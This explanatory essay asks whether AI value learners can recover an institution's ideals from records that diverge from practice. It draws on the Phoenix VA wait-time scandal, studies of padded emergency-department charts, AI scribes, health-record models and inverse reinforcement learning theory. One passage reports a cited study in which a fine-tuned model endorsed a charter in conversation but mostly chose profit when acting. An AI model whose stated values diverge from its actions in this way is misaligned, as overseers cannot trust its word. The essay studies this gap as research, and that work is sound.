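# Can AI systems learn an institution's ideals from records of practice that falls short of them?

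## What it would mean to learn an institution's ideals from its records

Hospitals, schools, courts and firms keep extensive records of their work, including patient charts, case files, lists of decisions and messages between staff. Developers train AI systems on such records, and some companies now sell their archives for this purpose. A system that will work inside an institution has to learn what the institution is trying to do. Researchers call an AI system a value learner if it infers goals or norms from data about people, so that nobody has to write them in by hand.

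Institutions, however, often depart from their stated purposes in practice, and their records may match neither the purposes nor the practice. Sociologists have studied the gap between stated purpose and practice since the 1970s, calling it decoupling. This gap is a problem for an AI system learning values from these records, because the data come from people who fell short of the standard the system is supposed to learn.

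### The Phoenix veterans' hospital

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to former members of the armed forces. Its mission statement is based on Abraham Lincoln's promise to "care for him who shall have borne the battle". In 2014 a whistleblower alleged that veterans had died waiting for appointments at the VA hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, and the department's watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, investigated. *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) could not establish that delays had caused deaths, but it compared the hospital's rules, its schedulers' habits and its figures in unusual detail.

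Under the rules, the patient names a desired date of care regardless of which slots are free, and the wait is counted from that date. Of the 40 primary-care schedulers and supervisors the investigators asked, 10 did this and 30 started from the doctor's availability. Typically a scheduler found an open slot, asked whether the veteran would take it, backed out of the program and then entered that slot's date as the one the veteran wanted. Eleven staff "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or were told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date. Twenty-eight of 55 staff had printed out patients' requests or received such printouts, which could sit in a desk for weeks before anyone added the patient to the official electronic waiting list.

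The hospital's data accordingly showed no wait for 66% of established patients' primary-care appointments in the 2013 financial year. The director claimed that half of new patients got an appointment within 14 days, using a figure from August 2013. The investigators sampled appointments and counted the wait from the earliest sign that the patient wanted care. They estimated that 16% of new patients were seen within 14 days that August, and 13% over the whole year. Nonprofit Quarterly's *IG Report Eviscerates VA over Phoenix* quotes their interim finding on 226 first appointments, for which the recorded wait averaged 24 days and the actual wait averaged 115 days.

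| Term | Meaning | Phoenix in 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | What an institution exists to do by its own standards, whether or not it does it or has written it down | Veterans who need care get it in time |
| Stated policy | The mission, values, codes and rules that the institution publishes | The patient sets the desired date; every request goes on the official list or into the schedule |
| Routine | What its members regularly do | Schedulers enter the next free slot as the desired date and hold requests on paper |
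| Record | What the institution writes down about its work | No wait for 66% of established patients' appointments |

The ideal in the first row has to be inferred, because no document or database states it and the mission is too general to settle how a clerk should book an appointment. Complaints are some of the best evidence for it. In July 2013 the director's office emailed all staff about "extraordinary" progress on waiting times. A program analyst replied that veterans were waiting 6 to 20 weeks for someone to create an appointment, which might then be only 14 days off, and called this "unethical and a disservice to our Veterans". The 14-day goal for new patients ran from the day staff created the appointment, so a clinic could meet it and still leave a veteran waiting for months. The analyst was therefore judging the hospital by a standard that appeared in neither the goal nor the routine.

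### Why policy and practice come apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have so much formal structure, meaning the blueprint of offices, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that link them. They proposed that organisations adopt this structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as proper. The usual explanation, that structure coordinates work, fit poorly with repeated findings that members broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. When a firm sets up a personnel department or a university hires a Nobel Prize winner, it gains legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not its work improves. Meyer and Rowan called these accepted ways of organising myths because people take them for granted without checking the results.

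General rules can fit particular cases badly, as when a conventional treatment makes little sense for a particular patient. Meyer and Rowan argue that close checking would then only make public "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency", so the organisation keeps its structure and its work apart. It leaves the work to professionals, inspects it lightly and lets its goals become vague. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, adding that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. If they are right, a decoupled institution tends not to collect the data that would best show whether its work serves its purpose, and a value learner will not find those data in its records.

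Phoenix fits this only in part, because VA headquarters did measure waiting times closely, but its numbers were wrong. Bromley and Powell (2012) give a later account that fits better in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They argue that growing demands for accountability push organisations to bring practice into line with policy, and that a gap then opens elsewhere. They distinguish policy-practice decoupling, where members do not do what the policy requires, from means-ends decoupling, where members follow a routine as written but its link to the purpose is weak or unknown. They hold that means-ends decoupling is now the more common and more damaging of the two, because it produces complicated internal structures and endless reform, and draws resources away from core goals.

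Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) give examples of both in *Decoupling revisited*. They interviewed the leaders of 200 charities around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing one, often because a funder required it. Where a charity then lacked the will or the skill to act on its plan, the plan was policy without practice. Their example of means-ends decoupling is auditing, where organisations actually set up audit committees and employees meet the auditors' demands for information, even when this does nothing for the organisation's performance or harms it. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, treat the UK police's adoption of part-time working as means-ends decoupling because it only marginally increased the number of part-time posts, but one could as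 easily call it a policy that was never put into practice.

An AI system can detect a policy-practice gap by comparing an institution's rule book with its conduct. This comparison won't detect means-ends decoupling, because in that case the conduct follows the rules.

Whether anyone still holds the ideal also depends partly on what caused the gap. If an organisation adopts a policy to gain legitimacy, the ideal may belong to regulators or funders. But Meyer and Rowan thought that such organisations run on the good faith of insiders, who may well believe in the ideal. Sometimes the gap serves leaders' interests. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US corporations came under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and some announced stock buybacks that they did not carry out. The owners of such a firm may hold a standard that the executives evade. When the people who must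 carry out a policy think it is wrong, what they routinely do may be a better guide to their ideals than the policy. Lack of capacity is the most hopeful cause, because people may want to meet a standard but be unable to. At least two of these causes were present at Phoenix, where about three employees handled new patients' requests from every point of entry and doctors' performance pay depended partly on the access figures.

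Gaps between an institution's policies and its practice can look alike from outside even when their causes differ. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations and found that practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons, even among firms under identical pressures. Where local units responded without central coordination, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged unplanned. The researchers drew on 359 interviews, which a model trained on the firms' files would not have.

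### Three ways a machine learns from records

The simplest approach is imitation. The developer collects pairs of situations and actions, and fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the standard version, behavioural cloning, and states that it assumes the expert acts optimally. Training reduces the average discrepancy between the model's actions and the expert's, so the model succeeds by matching whatever the expert did. A model trained this way on the Phoenix bookings would learn to enter the next free slot as the date the patient wanted, and it would be accurate by this measure.

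Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the goal behind observed behaviour. It searches for the reward function that best explains the behaviour, where a reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how good it is for the agent. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a driving example. A cloned driver learns to turn right at a certain intersection, whereas the inverse method tries to identify the features that made the expert's routes good, and the developer can then train a new driver on the recovered reward. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the new driver may outperform the expert. The method is therefore attractive for flawed institutions, since a system that had learned the goal could pursue it better than the staff did. But more than one goal can explain the same behaviour, and at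 Phoenix "keep the recorded wait short" explains the schedulers' conduct much better than "keep the wait short".

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) makes the same point about doctors who override the advice of clinical software. A primary-care doctor in an organisation that is paid for each service may refer a heart-failure patient to a cardiologist, even though she could start the right drug herself, because her workplace has trained her to refer. A reward function learned from her overrides would match local practice but not what is good for patients. The argument is based on how such organisations work and does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith.

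The remaining method is to train a language model on the institution's text. The model learns to predict the next word of ordinary documents, and so absorbs the facts, rules and motives they describe. Developers call this midtraining when it happens after the model's general training and before its training on tasks. Fine-tuning, the later step, uses examples of the behaviour they want. Text is a richer source than a table of bookings because it includes mission statements and complaints. But in 2010 VA headquarters circulated a memorandum that described many of the scheduling tricks in order to ban them, so a model could have learned the tricks from the policy against them. The paper requests would have been missing, because staff destroyed the printouts after entering the names on the official list. Even the investigators could not reconstruct those waits.

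### What would count as recovering an ideal

Suppose a developer trained a booking system on all the records Phoenix kept. If the system enters the date the patient asks for, as the directive requires, it has learned the stated policy. If it enters the next free slot, it has learned the routine. If it does whatever brings the recorded wait under 14 days, it has learned an outsider's requirement, which was imposed on the hospital from above and stood in employees' performance contracts until the scandal. Or its behaviour might shift with small changes in the data or the wording of a question. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, produced such a mixture when they trained models on a fictional charter for trading ships. After fine-tuning that included a few contrary examples, a model still endorsed the charter in conversation but mostly chose profit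 when it had to pick a ship.

A test of whether a system has recovered an institution's ideal therefore has to look at its choices in cases where the ideal, the stated policy and the routine call for different actions. The system has recovered the ideal if it acts on it in those cases and keeps doing so when targets and incentives change. The tester also needs evidence of the ideal from outside the training data. At Phoenix, the earliest sign that a patient wanted care provided a starting point for measuring the waits. The analyst's complaint supplies a useful test case, in which the hospital met its 14-day goal while veterans waited months to get an appointment created. A system that has learned only the hospital's goals and measures will report success in that case.

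Staff who depart from the rules sometimes serve the institution's purpose better than the rules do, so the test should not treat every departure as a failure. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that companies give an AI system the written procedure, while the organisation runs on that procedure plus exceptions, judgment and a memory of past repairs. They imagine a policy of showing an upset customer empathy before discussing a solution. An experienced agent skips this step when the customer only wants to know the amount of the refund and more empathy would make them angrier. They also cite an older study of copier technicians, who diagnosed faults with the help of stories about cases missing from the official documentation. A learner that has grasped the ideal would favour the technicians' practice over the manual, but the scheduling directive over the Phoenix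 schedulers' practice. A general preference for either documents or conduct would get one of these cases wrong.

An ideal that nobody practises may not be the institution's at all. On a strict reading of Meyer and Rowan, prompt care was an ideal that the public demanded of the VA, and the Phoenix hospital displayed it to satisfy them. Phoenix provides weak evidence against this reading. A quarter of the schedulers still entered the date the patient gave, several staff objected in writing, and the hospital's own ethics consultation concluded that the July announcement had left out important information. But the investigators reviewed more than a million emails and chose which to print, and an objector may speak for nobody else. Of the 30 schedulers who entered false dates, 10 said that someone had taught them to do it, and they may have thought it was the rule. Others acknowledged manipulating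 dates under pressure to meet the goals, which they could have done either because they shared the standard and fell short of it or because they were merely afraid of headquarters.

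## Emergency-department charts compared with what doctors did

The Phoenix investigators had to reconstruct waits afterwards from files and interviews. Records are easier to judge when an observer saw the events they describe. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed resident physicians, who are licensed doctors still training in a specialty, through two US emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. They compared each patient's chart with what the doctor had said and done at the bedside.

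The researchers looked at two parts of the chart. In the review of systems, the doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the heart, the skin and the digestive tract. In the physical examination, the doctor examines the patient by looking, listening and pressing. The residents knew that observers were watching and taping them, but the researchers had told them it was a time-and-motion study. If the residents had known that the study was about the accuracy of their charts, they might have asked more questions or recorded fewer.

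One of two emergency physicians on the team listened to each recording and ticked every body system that the doctor or the patient brought up. Observers, mostly undergraduates who had passed a video test, marked each examination manoeuvre on a checklist. If a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers classified it in the doctor's favour, to raise the count from the recording and lower the count from the chart. They also set aside chart entries that nobody could check, such as "respirations unlabored", which a doctor could write from the doorway. They kept entries such as "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor used a stethoscope.

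The median chart listed 14 systems reviewed, while the median recording contained 5. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems (38.5%), and observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 checkable examination entries (53.2%).

Much of the gap in the symptom review comes from one sentence, which residents wrote in 97 of 177 charts, stating that all other systems were negative. The researchers counted this as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Excluding that sentence, the recordings confirm 707 of 1,304 systems, or 54.2%, so nearly half of the systems residents entered individually still had no support. Charts with the sentence documented an average of about 14 systems, compared with 7.5 in charts without it, but the residents had discussed a median of 5 systems in one group and 4 in the other.

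The study covered only nine residents from one training programme, and senior doctors may write their charts differently. Three other residents withdrew their data over privacy concerns after learning the study's real purpose, which removed 60 of the 240 encounters. The student observers may have missed discreet manoeuvres or return visits to the bedside, which would make the charts look less accurate than they were. Being watched may also have made the residents more thorough than usual, which would make their charts look more accurate than they normally are.

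### Payment rules and automatic text

Until the 1990s, doctors used charts mainly to record their findings for later reference. In 1995 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, tied payment to what the chart contained. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that these rules, together with software that fills in text automatically, lead to entries for things doctors did not do.

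The incentive exists because insurers pay more for a more complex visit, and under the old rules a chart supported a high billing level only if it contained enough elements. *Assessing medical student documentation using simulated charts in emergency medicine* (2018) found that most of the students' practice charts fell to a lower billing level because sections were incomplete, often the review of systems or the physical examination. It recommended adding billing guidelines to the curriculum, which would teach students that the hospital is paid less when a chart lists too few elements.

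Berdahl and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They collected no billing codes and could not separate the effects of templates, copied text and delays in writing. They chose two sites partly to see whether local billing pressure changed the amount of false documentation, and each resident behaved much the same at both. This suggests that the influence of one hospital's billing office was not the cause, but a national rule or a habit formed in training could still be.

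A model trained to imitate these charts will do well by listing 14 systems for a typical patient. If the suggested cause is right, it will have learned what a payer wanted to see, much as a booking system at Phoenix could have learned the 14-day target. It will not have learned the doctors' routine, which was to discuss about five systems, or the mission, since diagnosing a twisted ankle does not require questions about every organ. It will also report examinations that nobody performed, because reports of those examinations usually follow a complaint of stomach pain in its training data.

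### The examinations that residents skipped

Berdahl and colleagues also asked whether the false entries were spread evenly. For three kinds of complaint and three regions of the body, they counted the documented examinations that the observers had not confirmed.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
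| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 unconfirmed | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When the examination matched the complaint, 7 of 101 entries lacked support. For all other combinations of examination and complaint, 75 of 155 did. The residents seem to have examined what they thought mattered and filled in the other entries without doing the examination.

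The residents were also selective about which parts of the body they examined beyond the site of the complaint. Observers confirmed 37 of 45 heart and lung examinations in patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, and 26 of 39 abdominal examinations in patients with chest complaints. The ear, nose and throat examination was the one they mostly skipped when the patient had come about something else. This is roughly what one would expect from a doctor trying to rule out dangerous conditions, since a heart attack can feel like stomach pain, while an ear infection rarely explains chest or abdominal complaints.

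The charts show this pattern only faintly. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, they list 55 examinations of the abdominal or genitourinary region, of which observers confirmed 52, and 33 ear, nose and throat examinations, of which observers confirmed 6. A model trained on the charts would therefore learn a much weaker preference for examining the region of the complaint than the residents actually had.

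It is harder to tell whether the pattern is a norm. A tired doctor who skips whatever seems safe to skip would produce the same table. The pattern would be a norm if colleagues objected to a skipped abdominal examination but not to a skipped ear examination, and someone would have to ask the staff to find out. The researchers had also not validated this analysis, and some cells in the table contain very small numbers.

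New US documentation guidelines for emergency visits, which took effect in January 2023, lend the norm some support. They dropped the mandatory history, examination and symptom review, and encouraged doctors to include only what they feel is medically relevant (Coleska, Meeker and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*). The residents had apparently been examining patients by a similar standard at least four years earlier. But the reform's main purpose was to reduce paperwork and bloated notes, so it is only indirect evidence of what doctors think a good examination is.

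Another ideal, that a chart should be accurate, is harder to learn from observation because neither the residents' conduct nor their charts express it. It appears in a position paper, quoted by Berdahl and colleagues, in which the American College of Physicians asks for concise notes that "reflect the information gathered". A system that learned only from watching these residents could pick up sound clinical priorities and still conclude that it is normal to record an ear examination that was never done.

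### Other records checked against observation

Inflated records also occur where US billing rules don't apply. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) studied 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital that films its operating room. The team must go through the surgical safety checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, while a nurse ticks off the items in the electronic record. According to the record, teams completed 89% of the items on average, but the videos showed that they completed 47%.

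Part of that difference comes from a strict definition. The researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a silent check of the patient's allergies counted as a failure. But speaking up is part of the checklist's purpose, which is to get everyone in the room to share information. The videos showed that the teams always held the first two checks in some form but skipped the last one in 9 of 45 operations. Recording only whether each check took place would have made practice look close to policy.

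Templates also appeal to doctors outside the US. In *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text*, Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) found that most of the Norwegian hospital doctors they interviewed liked templates for routine procedures, because the templates saved time and ensured that the note met all the documentation requirements.

Records can also omit information. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021, *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*) sent actors with scripted illnesses to 34 British general practitioners. Each script contained 34 to 56 pieces of information, but the average note included only about 12. Of the recorded items, 71% related to the doctor's chosen diagnosis. The researchers think that doctors, who usually write their notes after the consultation, remember and select what fits their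 conclusion. Some of the selection must have happened earlier, when the doctors chose which questions to ask, and comparing the notes with the scripts cannot separate the two. Either way, a model trained on such notes would overestimate how well the familiar symptoms predict a disease.

When the same doctors used software that suggested diagnoses and made symptoms easy to enter, the average number of coded items rose from about 2 to 12, and the share related to the diagnosis fell to 63%. Which symptoms a doctor records may therefore depend partly on how long they take to enter, and not only on the doctor's judgment about which ones matter.

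Older research also found that records left out things doctors had done more often than they included things doctors hadn't done. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009) describes a study in which records captured only 31% of the smoking advice that doctors gave. When doctors gave none, the records correctly showed none 99% of the time. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared recordings of 49 visits by patients of the veterans' health system with the notes from those visits, and judged most of the notes incomplete.

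These results suggest that it would be hard to correct a hospital's records with a single formula. If a chart records advice about smoking, the doctor probably gave it, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that the doctor didn't. In the emergency charts, an entry recording a normal ear examination in a patient with chest pain was probably false. A developer would need to know, for each kind of entry, who wanted it there and how much effort it took to record.

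### Charts after the billing rules changed

The US revised its billing rules for office visits in January 2021 and for emergency visits two years later. If payment had caused the padding, the notes should have changed after these revisions.

Office doctors report spending less time and effort documenting the review of systems after the coding changes. In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (2025), 60% of 85 primary-care doctors reported a significant drop, and another 24% a moderate one. Software logs show a much smaller effect. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (2023) analysed 18,392 physicians and found that documentation time eventually fell by 7 to 16 seconds per visit, depending on the specialty. The two findings may be compatible, because leaving out a paragraph that software inserts automatically saves little time.

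Coleska and colleagues compared bills from five emergency departments in one health system for the first three months of 2021, 2022 and 2023. Emergency visits have five ordinary billing levels. The share of visits at level 4 rose by about 7 percentage points and at level 5 by about 1.5, while level 3 fell by about 8. Critical care billing, whose rules had not changed, stayed steady, so the researchers attribute the shift to the new billing guidelines rather than to sicker patients. In *Teaching the New Ways*, Zapolsky, Cardell and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that the changes affect about 85% of emergency departments' relative value units, which US insurers use to price doctors' work.

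The new rules base the level on medical decision-making. A doctor who treats a minor injury can now justify a higher level by explaining why she did not order a scan, or why she considered a narcotic but did not prescribe it. The hospitals in the study gave staff ready-made phrases to help them apply the rules. The change may have made the records more informative, since they often lacked doctors' reasons before. It also allows a new kind of false entry that would be harder to catch, because an observer can see whether a doctor listened to a patient's lungs but not whether she considered a scan.

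None of these studies compared the new notes with what doctors did, so they cannot show whether charts became more truthful. The reform could still help a developer who wants an AI system to learn from the charts. If a phrase disappears from a hospital's charts in January 2023 while its doctors and patients stay the same, doctors probably wrote it for the payer. Entries that remain are more likely to reflect something the doctors themselves care about. The developer can make this comparison only if they keep the charts' dates and know when the rules changed, and it would fail if doctors changed their examinations along with their notes.

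### Models that predict the next entry

Developers now train models on more health records than people could check by hand. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe Comet, a family of models from Epic Systems, which makes record software for hospitals. They turned the histories of 118 million patients into sequences of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, and trained the models to predict the next event. Across 78 tasks, including forecasting disease and hospital admissions, Comet generally matched or beat models built for each task.

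Comet's training data included diagnosis codes, which also appear on bills, but no doctors' notes, and so no padded symptom reviews. Waxler and colleagues list errors in documentation and clinical practice among Comet's limitations. They also defined diseases in their tests partly by diagnosis codes, and note that such definitions do not always match what happened to the patient. If a hospital habitually records a condition that patients do not have, the tests count a model as correct when it predicts that code. Larger versions of Comet predicted the records better, but this kind of test cannot show whether they also predicted patients' actual health better.

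*EHR2Path* (2025) presents a similar model and states that the model predicts what staff will record next, which reflects both the patient's course and the hospital's habits of measurement and documentation. Filtering the data has limits too. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that software that flags statistically unusual records will miss those that follow a consistently biased process. The invented ear examinations would pass such a filter because they were the usual entry.

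Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that a related problem has no purely statistical solution. Their example is lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure in only some patients. If the decision to test depends on the lactate level itself, no analysis of the records can recover the untested patients' levels. Databases often fill the gap with a placeholder such as −1, which shows only that nobody ordered the test.

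Shahin and colleagues show that comparing hospitals does not reliably separate biology from habit, even though practice varies from place to place and biology should not. They construct pairs of models that generate exactly the same records, although the link between a patient's condition and the outcome is the same at every hospital in one model and differs between hospitals in the other. In a worked example, two hospitals with identical biology have a gap of 9.6 percentage points in outcomes among patients who look alike in the data, because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients. A pattern that holds across hospitals may also reflect a shared habit. The residents in Berdahl's study, for example, padded their charts to a similar degree at both sites.

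The proof concerns a patient's physical state, and an institution's ideals are connected to the data even less directly. Anyone who tries to infer clinicians' goals from their treatments faces the same difficulty, because the treatments respond to a condition that the record only partly captures. Shahin and colleagues find that tests performed on every patient partly solve the problem, because staff don't decide whom to test. The biology can then be identified under further conditions, such as the test capturing everything relevant to the outcome and working identically at every hospital. For charts, the equivalent would be to observe a random sample of visits, regardless of what the doctor wrote.

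### Models that write the notes

A model that writes records can repeat the habits of the people who wrote its training examples. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the summaries that patients receive on leaving hospital. Two medical annotators marked every statement in 100 doctors' summaries that the hospital notes did not support. Many of these were not errors, because the doctor may have known things that the notes left out. But a model trained to write such summaries from the notes alone learns to make up details of this kind.

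The researchers trained one copy of the language model Llama 2 on the original summaries and another on the same summaries with the unsupported statements removed. The copy trained on the originals produced 2.60 unsupported statements per summary, and the other produced 1.55. Both left out about the same number of key facts. GPT-4, a stronger model at the time, produced 0.70 unsupported statements per summary when shown five original examples, 0.40 when shown five cleaned ones and 0.45 when shown none. The original examples may therefore have made GPT-4 less faithful to a standard of accuracy that it already followed fairly well. The evidence for this is thin, because each GPT-4 figure is based on 20 summaries and the counts varied widely.

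Some developers avoid real charts. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used notes that a language model had written in a "Best Practice" format recommended by a panel of physicians. This keeps out the padding, but a model trained on these notes learns what the panel prescribes without any evidence of which instructions working doctors would defend or ignore.

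AI scribes can tie the record more directly to events by recording the conversation between doctor and patient and drafting a note for the doctor to review. A scribe that writes down only what is said would not list 14 systems when the conversation covered 5. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

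The study by Berdahl and colleagues gives no sign that human scribes, who follow doctors around, listen and write their notes, made the charts more accurate. Observation confirmed 36.7% of the symptom review in visits with a scribe and 40.1% in visits without one. All the visits with a scribe took place at one of the two hospitals, so the comparison is weak.

Physical examinations are a particular problem for software that works from sound. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) wanted the tool to capture the examination without their having to describe it aloud, which one called "a little bit awkward". An audio recording also can't show whether a doctor who says a patient's lungs are clear has listened to them. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), drafts may contain unsupported statements even when the doctor speaks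 clearly.

Payers also still have influence. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (2025) argues that companies that once sold scribes as a way to save doctors time increasingly sell them as a source of revenue. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026) compared 1,565 physicians and found that those who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than those who did not, partly because they saw more patients. Insurers did not reject more of their claims.

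Higher bills could mean that scribes capture work doctors used to leave out, or that they help hospitals exaggerate. Insurers suspect exaggeration. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, in a 2026 press release on AI in hospital billing, reports a sharp rise in maternity patients coded as having severe anaemia from blood loss, many of whom never received the expected treatment. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated and says that hospital patients have become sicker. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the makers of the tools blame the billing system. Each side has money at stake, and both rely on records whose accuracy is in question. Recordings of the visits would help settle the dispute, but GAO notes that some scribes do not keep them.

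## Inferring what an intensive-care unit aims at from how it treats patients

An accurate record would avoid the problems of the emergency-department charts, but it would still show only what the staff did, so a developer would have to infer what they were trying to achieve. Several research groups have tried to do this for intensive-care units, where a hospital treats its sickest patients and records their vital signs, tests and treatments day and night. Staff in these units also respond to pressures unrelated to the patient they are treating. When every bed is full and another patient is on the way, staff may have to move someone out early.

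### From treatments to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a simplified model of the work, in which the developer defines the states a patient can be in, the actions staff can take, and the probability that each action moves the patient from one state to another. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) sorted patients with dangerously low blood pressure into 200 states by their vital signs and blood tests. Staff could choose among four actions: no treatment, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels), a rapid dose of epinephrine, or both.

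The algorithm has to find the reward function, which developers often write as a list of features, such as normal blood pressure or hours on a ventilator, each with an unknown weight. It starts with a guess at the weights and calculates the value of each action in each state, counting both the immediate reward and the likely rewards from the patient's later states. From these values it predicts how often staff would choose each action. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process until its predictions match the records as closely as possible.

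To get from values to predicted choices, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people decide. Some earlier methods, according to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), required the expert's behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, which fits badly because real experts make mistakes. A common assumption now is noisy rationality: people usually choose the better action, and they choose a worse one less often the more it costs. Formally, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

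P(action) = exp(value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(value) over all available actions

If one action is worth 1 unit more than another, staff will choose it about 2.7 times as often, and if it is worth 2 units more, about 7.4 times as often. The units have no meaning outside the formula. They measure how consistently staff choose an action, which the method treats as a sign of how much they value its results. The method assumes that mistakes are random, so it will treat a mistake that staff repeat day after day as a preference.

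Even the behaviour of noisily rational staff would fit more than one reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour alone determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the patient's state. For example, a reward function could add points when a patient's temperature returns to normal and deduct them when it leaves the normal range or the stay ends. With suitable discounting, the points cancel out, so staff would choose the same treatments with or without them.

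Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe an earlier study that inferred how much weight clinicians gave to seven criteria when making decisions about ventilators and sedatives. A treatment policy based on the inferred weights matched the clinicians' sedative doses 54.2% of the time. A policy that gave all seven criteria equal weight matched them 53.5% of the time, although the two sets of weights were very different. Riachi and colleagues suggest that the results were similar because the criteria overlap. Taking a patient off the ventilator too soon disturbs the vital signs and may add hours on the ventilator later, so a reward function that penalises either effect will lead to similar treatment.

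### A full ward that discharges patients early

Pressure also makes a ward's aims harder to infer. In an invented example, a ward discharges 90% of patients early when it is full, so the odds of early discharge are 9 to 1. Under noisy rationality, the difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the learner infers that the ward prefers early discharge by ln 9 = 2.20 units. A system that adopted this preference would discharge 90% of patients early even if the ward were half empty.

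Now suppose that the staff want to keep their patients but a shortage of beds pushes them to discharge them. Let *d* be how much the ward values keeping a patient, and *b* the strength of the pressure to discharge. The logarithm of the odds of discharge is then *b* − *d*. The records show that this difference is 2.20, but they do not determine *b* or *d* separately.

| Pressure towards discharge (*b*) | Value of keeping the patient (*d*) | What the ward would do without the pressure |
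| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.20 | Discharge 90% early |
| 2.20 | 0 | Discharge half early |
| 3.58 | 1.39 | Keep 80% |
| 7.20 | 5.00 | Keep 99% |

Every row predicts the same conduct on a full ward, so collecting more records from full days would only make the estimate of 2.20 more precise. Records from quiet days can help if the developer assumes that the pressure on those days is zero, an assumption that does not come from the records. If the ward keeps 80% of its patients on quiet days, *d* must then be ln 4 = 1.39 and *b* on full days must be 3.58, as in the third row.

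### Why any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They define a planner as a function that turns a reward function (the goal) into a policy (a choice of action for every situation). The planner includes a person's skill, biases and errors, and for a ward it would include the pressure *b*. The learner must split the observed policy into a planner and a reward function.

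Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. The ward's conduct is therefore as compatible with wanting patients to suffer as with wanting them to recover. More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the agent would do in every situation. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that a system in this position has no safe option, because whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

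Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do in other fields, may not reveal what anyone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. They construct three such pairs, which they call degenerate, that are nearly as simple as possible but useless as accounts of what anyone wants.

| Planner | Reward function | Meaning for the ward |
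| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The ward wants nothing and just follows its routine |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else | The ward wants to do exactly what it does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 for anything else | The ward wants to avoid everything it does, and always fails |

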